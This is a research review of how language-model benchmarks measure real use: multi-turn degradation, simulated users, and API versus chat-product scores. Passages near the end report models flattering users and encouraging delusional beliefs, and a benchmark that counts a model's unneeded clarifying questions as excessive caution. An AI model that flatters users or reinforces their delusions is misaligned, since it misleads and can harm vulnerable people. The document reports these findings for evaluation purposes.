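FrontierCode's descriptions are also only a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. An AI model adapts some of the tests to the names and wording that the agent chose, so that agents aren't penalized for details the request never specified. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Because FrontierCode changes request length, task difficulty and the metric together, these scores don't show how much each change affects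 the results.

### Office work

Most office work can't be checked by running tests, so *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, has professionals compare a model's work with a person's. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work that experienced professionals had done, such as presentations and spreadsheets. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. The model receives a detailed brief, often with reference files, and has to produce the finished work.

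For 220 of these tasks, experts from the same occupation saw the request and ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. In 2025 they judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the human version or better, the best result of the seven models tested. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons.

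Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses and rated about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic and nearly half as acceptable but weaker than the human version. In the other 23%, they preferred GPT-5's version. The same win rate therefore means something different to an employer who needs an adequate draft than to one who needs the best available work.

Expert grading takes over an hour per comparison, and some later studies use LLM judges instead. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses GDPval tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. In a check with two other judge models, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time, but this doesn't show that they would agree with professionals. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons.

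Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what a task requires is often part of the job, and that their prompts remove this step. To test how much this matters, they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

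This agrees with the RealSWE results, but it comes from one model and an earlier version of the tasks. The experiment also removed several kinds of information at once, so it can't show which mattered. Formatting probably caused some unfair losses, because an expert may prefer a layout that only the full brief requested. Removing directions to the data is a better test of the model, since it could have found the data by searching the files. *LHAW* (2026) also removes information from long tasks, including simulated office work, but its prompt warns the agent that "critical information" may be missing and tells it to ask the user. People seldom add such a warning to incomplete requests, since they often don't realise they have left anything out.

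## Requests revealed over several turns

In most of the coding and office tests described so far, the model has to work from a single message. In ordinary use, people can add details they left out of their first request. A model often does much worse when it receives facts over several messages than when it receives the same facts all at once.

The main evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One of the instructions is a school mathematics problem from GSM8K. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour for a fight with his sister, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

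When the problem is split across several messages, the first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting will probably say 3 hours and then have to change its answer.

In most of the tasks, the language model GPT-4o mini simulates the user. It starts with the overall goal, and after each reply it chooses the piece of the instruction that best fits the conversation, rewords it and sends it. The tested model isn't told that more information is coming. The original benchmark's scoring rule applies to each complete answer, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or no pieces remain. The model may therefore get several attempts, whereas it gets only one when it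 receives the whole instruction at once.

As a control, the researchers also sent all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. If splitting the instructions had removed information or made them confusing, scores would fall with this format too.

### The size of the drop

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs per instruction. The table shows the models' average score on each of the six tasks. The first four tasks are pass/fail, and the last two give partial credit. Two models didn't do the summaries.

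| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Tool calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Mathematics problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries of documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

With all the pieces in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Selection partly accounts for this figure, because the researchers had already discarded instructions on which scores fell by more than a fifth in this format during trial runs. That filter was a sensible way to ensure the pieces contained the whole task, but it makes the control weak evidence about rewording in general.

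The 39% average drop reported in the paper's abstract is relative. For each model and task, the researchers divided the score when the instruction was given in pieces by the score when it was given whole, and the average ratio was 61%. A fall from 22 to 14 on summaries therefore counts about as much as a fall from 90 to 57 on tool calls. A figure caption gives 35% without defining it, probably meaning percentage points on the four pass/fail tasks, where the average over all models falls from 84% to 49%. The introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which matches neither calculation.

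Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

Few people reveal a request in five steps, so the researchers took 31 instructions and split each into between two and eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable with only two pieces. But neither model got worse when translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each part of a translation can mostly be done without the others, whereas the fact about melting changes the whole answer to the snowball problem.

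### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer solve some problems, or that it solves them less consistently. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi compared the ten scores for each instruction:

Aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores

Unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

They then averaged each measure over the instructions. Between the whole instructions and the pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

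These percentages describe changes in two different quantities, so they aren't shares of the loss, but they can be roughly converted into points. When instructions came in pieces, the gap between good and bad runs averaged about 50 points, so with whole instructions it must have been about 24. If aptitude started at 85, a 16% fall takes about 14 points off the good runs. The bad runs lose those 14 points and another 26 from the wider gap, so lower aptitude explains about a third of their loss and greater unreliability explains the rest.

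The pass/fail tasks exaggerate this contrast. A problem that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that drops from ten successes to six on every problem therefore loses no aptitude, although a person who tries once now fails 40% of the time. The result still shows that models seldom lose all ability to solve a problem, so a second conversation is often worth trying.

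Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the unreliability in conversations. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction in one message, setting the temperature to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When the instruction was spread over a conversation, unreliability stayed at about 30 even with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Small differences between runs remain at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

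### The effect of earlier answers

One experiment shows that the earlier conversation itself lowers scores. After revealing all the pieces of a request, the simulated user repeated them in a final message, and the model could answer again. GPT-4o averaged 59% on the four pass/fail tasks without this summary and 77% with it. When the same list was the only message, it averaged 91%, 14 points higher than when the list came at the end of the longer conversation.

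The likely cause is that models answer too early and then build on their own guesses. On the programming and mathematics tasks, scores averaged 31% when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns and 64% when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since a model may wait longer on some kinds of problem than on others, but other results support the same explanation. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from whole instructions, which suggests that they still contained parts of earlier attempts. Sinha and colleagues also found, in work on long tasks, that a model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the conversation.

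Laban and Hayashi therefore advise people to have the model collect everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new conversation.

### Whether the simulated user is to blame

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the test counts a failure of communication as a failure of the model. If a model assumes that no snowballs melt, the simulated user sends the next fact without objecting, and the model may take this as a sign that its answer was acceptable. An early guess can also be reasonable, because developers train models to be helpful and many people would rather have a provisional answer than a question.

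This criticism of the simulator is fair. Real users do object, as the coding sessions in SWE-chat show, and an objection might lead the model to drop a wrong assumption. A simulated user who never objects could therefore make the test overestimate the problem. But Laban and Hayashi expect their test to underestimate it, because their simulated user always supplies every fact and never gives up. Neither study measures which effect is larger.

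Liu and colleagues also say that the original study revealed the pieces in random order, which could make a task incoherent. This doesn't match Laban and Hayashi's description, in which the simulator chooses a piece that fits and the researchers checked beforehand that the pieces still worked when shuffled. In any case, order seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues put the pieces in a logical order, GPT-4o mini averaged 53.6% on the four pass/fail tasks, compared with 50.4% in the original study. GPT-5.2, a newer and much stronger model, still fell from 92.7% to 48.5%. (Its four scores for whole instructions actually average 91.1%.)

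They claim more broadly that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user wants. As evidence, they say that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance, but 60% is roughly the share that models kept. The claim about missing information is also hard to reconcile with the test, where every fact has been revealed by the last turn.

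The researchers tested a remedy in which a second model rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following general rules drawn from a few earlier failures. This raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6%, which suggests that the conversation contains the information the model needs. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o mini's score by only 3 points, so forgetting is probably not the main cause.

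Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, also left the model unchanged, but labelled each earlier message by its estimated relevance before asking for the final answer. Scores rose in all nine combinations of three older models and three tasks. The labels may not explain all of the gain, since in one of the paper's examples, about students in a dance class, the method marks a fact needed for the answer as "uncertain".

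### Training a model to wait

In *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide the strongest evidence that models can overcome the problem. They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the first of two stages, the models learned from example conversations to hold back an answer, or ask for a missing detail, until they had all the facts.

The second stage used each model as its own teacher, so no stronger model had to supply the answers. One copy received all the pieces in a single message. Another received them over a conversation, writing its own replies along the way, and had the same facts by the last turn. Training then moved the second copy's probabilities for each token of the final answer closer to the first copy's.

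On mathematics problems given in pieces over several turns, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 44.7% to 55.6% after the first stage of training and to 71.7% after the second. That is about the same as the 71.5% it scored before training when all the pieces came in one message. The other four models reached 92% to 100% of their earlier single-message scores. With a little more training, most of the improvement carried over to database queries and tool calls, but the smallest model's score fell by 7.6 points when all the pieces came in one message.

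This shows that the models could already solve the problems and that training could bring out that ability in conversation, but not that they became better conversation partners in general. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the models on requests cut up in the same way, with simulated users who always supplied the missing facts, so waiting for more information was nearly always right. The test didn't include users whose first request is already clear enough, who may be annoyed by a model that keeps asking for more. An early trial in which the simulated user gave false numbers and later corrected them went about as well as the ordinary conversations.

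### Newer models in longer conversations

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these comparisons of whole and divided requests. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3. The benchmark, from the Chinese company Tencent, has 209 conversations in Chinese, each 12 to 76 turns long.

The researchers studied failed conversations with a real chatbot, identified six recurring problems, and wrote new conversations based on them. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and more than 40 turns later asks for flower suggestions for the home. A model that suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats, fails the task. Other conversations test whether the model uses the latest of several revised prices, or holds back a plan until the agreed conditions for acting are met.

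Each answer has a checklist of about 30 requirements on average. One score gives partial credit, with more weight for important requirements, and a second, stricter score requires the answer to meet all of them.

| Model | Partial credit | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 75.8 | 39.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.2 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.8 | 30.4 |

GPT-5.5's omissions must be concentrated in some of its answers. If it met each of 30 requirements independently 77% of the time, it would almost never meet them all, but it does in two out of five answers.

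These results show that strong models still have trouble with long conversations, but not how much of the trouble comes from the conversation itself, because Ye and colleagues didn't also give the models the same facts in a single message. They also chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because the tasks were difficult for models, which lowers scores. Turning on reasoning raised partial credit by 7 to 14 points in five model families, unlike in Laban and Hayashi's test, but it might have helped just as much with a single message.

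*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, although it measures undesirable behaviour such as flattery, not success at tasks. The models ranked similarly on opening messages and on later turns of real conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the exceptions, falling from sixth place on opening messages to 14th of 16 in the longer conversations.

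### Users who are vague, hostile or change their minds

The simulated users in most of these tests are patient and consistent. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RUT-Bench to test how models cope with users who are not. The researchers began with seven kinds of user behaviour based on theories of conversation, one ideal and six difficult. GPT-5.4 then sorted 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, into the seven kinds. It classed 22.6% of them as difficult, most often because the user had left out information.

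The logs were used to check the categories, but the test messages did not come from them. Yang and colleagues built 234 tasks in simulated software, such as a booking system, and had a language model write a clear set of user messages for each. A model then rewrote each set in six ways: removing a necessary detail, burying the request in irrelevant facts, mentioning options that don't exist, straying to other goals, adding contradictory conditions, or making the tone hostile. With the originals, this gave seven versions of each task, or 1,638 in total.

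None of the 19 models tested succeeded more than 40% of the time overall. The table gives the average success rate of the five leading commercial models for each kind of user.

| User behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 42.9% |
| Changes goal | 39.3% |
| Impatient or hostile | 38.1% |
| Gives too much information | 35.9% |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 33.7% |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 31.8% |
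| Leaves out information | 23.5% |

Difficult users explain only a small part of the low scores. GPT-5.4, the best model overall at 37.3%, completed 44.0% of tasks for ideal users, and no model did better than 44.9% with them. The main reason is probably the scoring, which requires a model to make every essential tool call in an approved order and leave the software in the right state. The most common failure was making calls in the wrong order, such as changing a record without looking it up first. Some of these attempts might have passed under τ-bench's rule, which mainly checks the final database.

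The overall score also gives all seven behaviours equal weight, although 77.4% of the WildChat conversations were in the ideal group. If the ideal group were weighted at that share and the other six behaviours split the rest equally, GPT-5.4 would score about 42%.

The large drop for missing information needs careful interpretation because RUT-Bench fixes its user messages in advance, with an average of 1.69 per task. Asking for the missing detail is often the best thing a model can do, but here the user can't give a useful reply. Yang and colleagues tried to ensure that the model could infer every detail from the context. They count stopping to ask as excessive caution, though a customer might prefer a question to a wrong booking.

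### Simulated users compared with people

A live simulator may not answer questions as a person would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports the largest direct comparison. In it, 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent and instructions as the 31 simulators they were compared with.

An index from 0 to 100 combines six measures of how closely simulated users match real ones. Four compare the users' style, how much information they give at a time, their requests for clarification, and their reactions to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rate and the users' ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulators were too polite and too much alike, gave their details early, and rarely protested when the agent made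 a mistake. The agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people, and the simulators rated it too highly.

The success rates are more encouraging than the index. The researchers grouped the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates for simulated and human customers at each level. The average difference was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. A simulator can behave quite unlike a person and still give a similar success rate, at least when averaged over many tasks.

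In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared customers simulated by language models with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. With simulated customers, the measured success rate was too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the scores. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

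Making simulators more realistic is harder than choosing a stronger model. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues trained models on the human side of real conversations and found that assistants did substantially worse with these more realistic simulated users. But UserLM-8B, a small model of this type, scored 62.0 on the index above, below GPT-4o mini's 72.1. Training on general conversations may not teach a model to act like a customer with a specific errand.

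Another approach gives the simulator a persona, a description of how a particular kind of person behaves. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes Persona Policies, a method that searches for a program to generate these personas. It keeps the programs whose personas make conversations harder to tell from real ones and cover a wider range of human behaviour, while leaving the customer's goal unchanged. People who didn't know the source judged 80.4% of the resulting conversations to be human, compared with 46.5% for the ordinary simulator.

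That is a clear gain in realism, but even when the conversations are convincing, an agent's success rate may differ from its rate with real customers. The method also needs real conversations from the same field, which a company may not have before launching a product. *PersonaEval* (2026), a persona system for testing surveys, chatbots and websites, leaves calibration against human data to future work.

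### What a simulator can establish

Simulators are most useful for controlled comparisons. Laban and Hayashi could give a model the same facts all at once or gradually, thousands of times, which would be very expensive with people and hard to repeat exactly. Their result shows that receiving facts gradually can ruin an answer the model could otherwise give, and this holds even if the simulated user isn't typical. Developers can use the same test to see whether a change helps.

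Such a test still needs human checks. Laban and Hayashi reviewed their divided instructions by hand and inspected about 200 conversations. They found that simulation errors put the model at a disadvantage less than 2% of the time. Eight reviewers found more problems in a later test, described in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026). Its generated conversations often treated a detail as essential when it only confirmed what the model would have assumed anyway. After repairs, 423 of the 504 conversations remained.

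A user simulator can't show how often an agent will fail in real use, because that depends on how often people leave things out, object or give up. It is also a poor guide to whether people will be satisfied. If two agents score only a few points apart, the choice of simulator could decide which one appears better. The same doubts apply to simulated patients in tests of medical advice.

A developer can reduce this uncertainty by having people do a sample of the same tasks. With 165 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is still about 8 points. The people in these studies were also role-playing, and someone pretending to want a refund has less reason to argue with the agent or notice a mistake than a customer who is owed the money.

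## The same prompts through the API and the chat product

Most of the tests described so far used an API, which gives the model little more than the text the evaluator sends. Someone who types the same text into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is using a product built around a model, and several parts of that product can change the answer.

### What a chat product adds

One addition is a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with one that contains current information and guidance on behaviour. Anthropic's updates to this prompt don't apply to the API. The company publishes the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses in other chats.

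The product also determines which model and settings handle each message, which is called routing. Routing can depend on the user's subscription, on a feature the company is testing on some accounts, or on the message itself. For example, ChatGPT has a health mode that turns on when it detects a question about the user's own health. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) selected this mode for 50 health questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health.

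The product may also add memories, saved preferences or search results to the prompt. After the model answers, filters can block or change the text, and the display adds headings and links. Developers who use the API can build similar features, but they can't copy hidden instructions and filters.

### The same prompts sent both ways

Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect of these layers on benchmark scores by comparing seven chat systems with their closest API versions: GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT; Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes.

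Six of the nine benchmarks were general tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Running them in full through a chat site would have taken too long, so the researchers used a published selection of 858 of the 28,659 questions. They added samples from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and from AA-Omniscience, leaving unanswered questions out of the score. The ninth benchmark, AITA, uses forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post comes in two versions, and the poster is in the wrong in only one of them. A model fails the pair if it sides with the poster both times.

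A program typed each prompt into the chat site in an ordinary browser. It waited until every browser and API connection was ready, then sent the prompt to all of them within seconds. The researchers repeated this five times per question, with memory and chat history turned off. They also turned off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such setting, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both the API and the chat site, with a request not to search. The same software graded both sets of answers.

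The table shows the average score of the seven systems, in percent, and the rank correlation between their order through the API and in the chat products.

| Benchmark | API | Chat product | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | 98.7 | 97.0 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | 94.7 | 93.2 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | 93.8 | 88.5 | 0.50 |
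| BBQ | 93.3 | 91.1 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | 49.9 | 46.0 | 0.96 |
| AITA | 79.1 | 67.2 | 0.50 |

Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat product, with a margin of error of about 2 points. All seven systems had a higher average through the API, although chat scores were higher in seven of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. Without AITA, the gap is about 2.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest drop on AITA, from 72.6% to 44.2%, which means that in the chat product it sided with the author both times in more than half of the pairs.

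The chat products were also less consistent than the API. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat products.

GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 94% through the API to 75% in ChatGPT on WinoGrande, a test of what a missing word in a sentence refers to. The drop varied widely between the five runs, so ChatGPT may not have handled the questions in the same way each time. Less reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-5.4 scored 85% through the API even with reasoning turned off.

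Wang and colleagues write that moving from the API to the chat product can lower performance as much as going back a full model version, but in their tests going back a version would usually have raised the score. The older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored higher than GPT-5.4 without reasoning on eight of the nine benchmarks. Their figure for the version difference, 4.5 points, is the average size of the gap on each benchmark, regardless of which model scored higher.

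### How the rankings changed

The rank correlations averaged 0.52, so the order of the systems through the API was only a rough guide to their order in the chat products. Agreement was highest where the systems' scores were far apart. On AA-Omniscience, their API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, and the correlation was 0.96. On MMLU, they ranged from 93.0% to 96.4%, a difference of about three questions in the 96-question sample, and the correlation was 0.11.

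One of the reversals was on WinoGrande. Through the API, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87.3%, a lead of 5.1 points for the larger model. In the chat product, Sonnet fell to 88.3% and Haiku rose to 89.0%. Haiku's 0.7-point lead amounts to less than one of the 133 questions, so it is safer to conclude that Sonnet's advantage disappeared than that Haiku is better.

With scores this close, two sets of API runs would also rank the systems somewhat differently. With only seven systems, each correlation is imprecise, since even two random orders would often have a correlation of 0.4 or more, positive or negative. The overall pattern is the same as with reworded prompts.

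### Trying to reproduce the product through the API

If hidden instructions caused the gap, adding them to the API prompt should remove it. Wang and colleagues tried this with five of the systems, using system prompts that had circulated publicly. They report that the average difference between API and chat scores, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The paper's individual results give smaller averages, 3.8 points before and 4.2 after. By either calculation, adding the prompts didn't noticeably narrow the gap.

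The prompts lowered API scores overall, and the five systems' average lead through the API over the chat products shrank from 3.4 points to about 0.5. But on individual benchmarks, the prompts often moved API scores further from the products' scores. On HellaSwag, adding the prompt lowered GPT-5.3's score from 88% to 63%, while ChatGPT scored 91%. On AITA, the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 79% to 88%, while the Claude product scored 68%. An evaluator who looked only at the average might think the prompts had reproduced the products.

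The prompts did lower the API's agreement between runs from 97.2% to 95.4%, about the same level as the chat products. Hidden instructions may therefore account for much of the extra variation. They could also explain more of the accuracy gap than this test suggests, because the circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

The researchers also varied two sampling settings, temperature and top-p, and the amount of reasoning. The sampling settings made no significant difference. More reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests, raising GPT-5.4's HellaSwag score from 92.1% to 94.4%. However, they tried these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were fairly small. AITA and WinoGrande, which had the largest gaps, would have been a better test.

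### What the comparison leaves open

The main uncertainty is whether each pair used the same model. Companies don't reveal exactly which version answers a chat message, so part of the gap could come from a different version instead of the layers around the model. Companies might also treat accounts differently. On BBQ, three ChatGPT accounts with the same subscription scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, a difference that wasn't quite statistically significant. Either explanation would still matter to chat users, because they get whatever the company provides.

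The paper describes opening a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes sending all 200 BBQ questions one after another in a single session. The difference probably had little effect, since a repeat with new chats gave nearly the same scores for the two systems checked.

The prompts were also unlike ordinary messages. The ARC-Challenge prompts, for instance, included 25 solved examples before the question. A chat company has little reason to tune its product for such prompts, and the gap between the API and the chat product could be larger or smaller for a normal request. Turning off memory made the comparison cleaner but removed a feature many people use.

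### Search, sources and style

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of web search in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They sent 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, to GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through logged-out ChatGPT. On each, they asked every question three times with search on and three times with it off, for a total of 4,812 responses. The table shows accuracy in percent.

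| Benchmark | API, search off | ChatGPT, search off | API, search on | ChatGPT, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench | 88.5 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

Search lowered accuracy in every case and reversed the order on SafetyBench, where ChatGPT came out ahead. BBQ questions already contain the facts needed to answer them, or are meant to have no definite answer, so a search can add little except distraction. These results therefore don't show that search makes answers worse in general, and questions about recent events would be a fairer test of its value.

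With search off, the model scored higher on BBQ through the API than in ChatGPT, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Wang and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found that it scored higher in ChatGPT (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%). The two studies used different questions and account types, so neither gap can serve as a fixed correction to API scores.

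Averages also hid some of the variation, since 6% to 21% of questions, depending on the condition, got different answers across the three runs. With search off, two BBQ answers differed about 9% of the time when both came from the API, 10% when both came from ChatGPT and 13% when one came from each. The choice between the API and ChatGPT therefore has an effect beyond random variation, but random variation accounts for most of the disagreement.

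The answers also looked quite different. With search off, 39% of the API's SafetyBench responses contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of ChatGPT's. With search on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the API's answers and ChatGPT's. Pu and colleagues provide a baseline for GPT-5.4 on health questions. Two answers from the API, or two from ChatGPT, shared about 17% of their cited pages, while one from each shared 11%. Most of the variation in cited pages would therefore appear even if everyone used the API.

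Pu and colleagues also found that differences in style can reverse from one model to the next. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT asked for more information in 76% of responses and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT did so in 52% and the API in 77%. The API and ChatGPT differed much less in which medical conditions, tests and treatments their answers mentioned.

The gap between the API and the chat product can be larger in longer conversations. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as in the chat product. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI provides these API versions so that people can evaluate the models used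 in ChatGPT. When the researchers tested one API version at two dates two months apart, its behaviour had reversed, so an API score can go out of date even if the model name stays the same.

### Real users' accounts

In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) studied what happens when personalisation is left on. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their own logged-in accounts and copied back the answers. For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly through the API to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier messages.

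Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of responses from the API but only 35% of those from users' accounts. People may want more variety in recommendations, but it is harder to defend on a factual question. On one MMLU medical question, the responses from users' accounts included all four possible answers.

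The four benchmark questions can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose questions on which the API's answers already varied. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because users' accounts had hidden instructions and other product features as well as memories. Wang and colleagues' later study found differences with memory off. A third group of logged-in accounts with no history would have helped to separate the effect of personalisation from that of the other features.

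A further experiment did separate them by using only the API. The researchers gave the models 514 MMLU questions as ten simulated users, each with a chat history or a short personal profile. Scores varied more between these users than between ordinary repeated runs, and Gemini's were lower than in any run without the added text. The variation was comparable to the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a public MMLU leaderboard. Personalisation could therefore reorder the models, unless it lowered every model's score by about the same amount. Testing the other leading models with the same simulated users would show which happens.

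### What a published score should say about access

A score should include enough detail to identify the system that produced it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends stating the model, its reasoning setting, the tools it could use, the software around it, the safeguards and the budget, along with the claim the test is meant to support. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to use the models that way.

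For a chat product, the report should also give the subscription, whether the tester was logged in, whether memory and search were on, the dates and the number of runs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, for instance, scored 75% on WinoGrande over five runs in ChatGPT Enterprise in March 2026 with memory and tools off, and 94% through the API with no system prompt. The API score would be more useful to a company building its own product on the API, but the company's instructions and filters could change that score too.

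In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs its safety evaluations without the safeguards used in its products. This is a sensible way to test the model itself, but the results don't measure how often ChatGPT users see unsafe answers.

Independent evaluators can't easily fill this gap, because chat sites limit automated use and their terms may forbid it. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies to offer researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product, including its settings. Until then, an evaluator can at least run a sample of the questions through the chat product and publish both scores.

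## Test sets drawn from recorded user conversations

Sending benchmark questions through a chat product makes the setting more realistic, but the questions may still be unlike anything its users type. Evaluators can instead take questions from logs, which are records of past conversations. They can also use people's reactions in the logs to judge the answers, or replay old conversations with a new model.

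### What people ask for

More than a billion people use ChatGPT. In 2025, about three-quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The same three uses lead in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), but messages involving images and other media are growing fastest and now make up 7.8% of the total. Outside work, people mostly ask for information. They are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something, such as code or edited text, when they are at work.

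Coding made up 35% of use on Claude.ai in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. In January, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on the site, with the ten most common making up 24% of conversations. By Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), that share had fallen to 19%, so even a perfect test of those ten tasks would leave out about four-fifths of conversations.

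OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

### What benchmarks cover

The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* compares common uses of AI with the benchmarks that leading AI companies reported in 2025. The researchers used a survey of 18,000 Danish workers and more than four million Claude prompts, and sorted the 100 most common tasks into six abilities. Technical help came first at 65.1% and reviewing someone's work second at 58.9%, with some tasks counted under both. The high figure for technical help may partly reflect how many programmers use Claude. The researchers found no benchmark for reviewing work or for restructuring data, such as converting a list of references to another style.

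A benchmark can also be labelled as a test of an ability but cover only part of it. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that lets people check whether benchmarks have this problem for their intended use. The user describes the use, and a language model writes three sample questions for it. The tool then finds the items most similar to those questions among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and an LLM judge removes those that are clearly off topic.

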